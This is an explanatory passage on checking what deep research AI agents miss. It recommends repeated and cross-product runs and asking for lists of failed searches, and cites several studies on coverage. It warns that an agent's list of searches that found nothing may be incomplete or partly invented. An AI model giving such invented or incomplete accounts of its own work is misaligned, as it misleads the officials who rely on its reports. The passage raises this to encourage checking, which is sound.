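If one run has a 30% chance of finding the plant's closure, two independent runs have a 51% chance that at least one finds it (1 − 0.7²). *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* found that combining three runs of the same request roughly doubled the number of papers, from about 20 to 40 for ChatGPT and from about 38 to 81 for Claude, but it did not measure whether the additional papers mattered or led to better decisions.

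Agreement between two runs is also weak evidence that nothing is missing, because both use the same model and often the same search engine. When Xiao and colleagues repeated their searches, an agent's choice of documents tended to shift the evidence on a given question in a similar way. Running a second company's product may therefore add more than running the first one again. Of the 157 papers that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini cited across nine runs, 136 were cited by only one product.

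The official can also ask what the agent looked for and did not find, preferably in the original request. For example, the request could ask for a list of searches that found nothing and the best evidence against each type of bus. If the report is already finished, asking for a separate list is safer than asking for a new version, because *Beyond Single-shot Writing* found deep research agents unreliable at revising reports over several rounds of feedback. The list could be incomplete or partly invented, so the official should check it against the activity history if the product provides one.

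In the closest test of this advice, Choubey and colleagues found that agents covered more when they had to list in advance what they needed to find. But they built that requirement into their system and did not test whether a similar instruction in a user's request would have the same effect.
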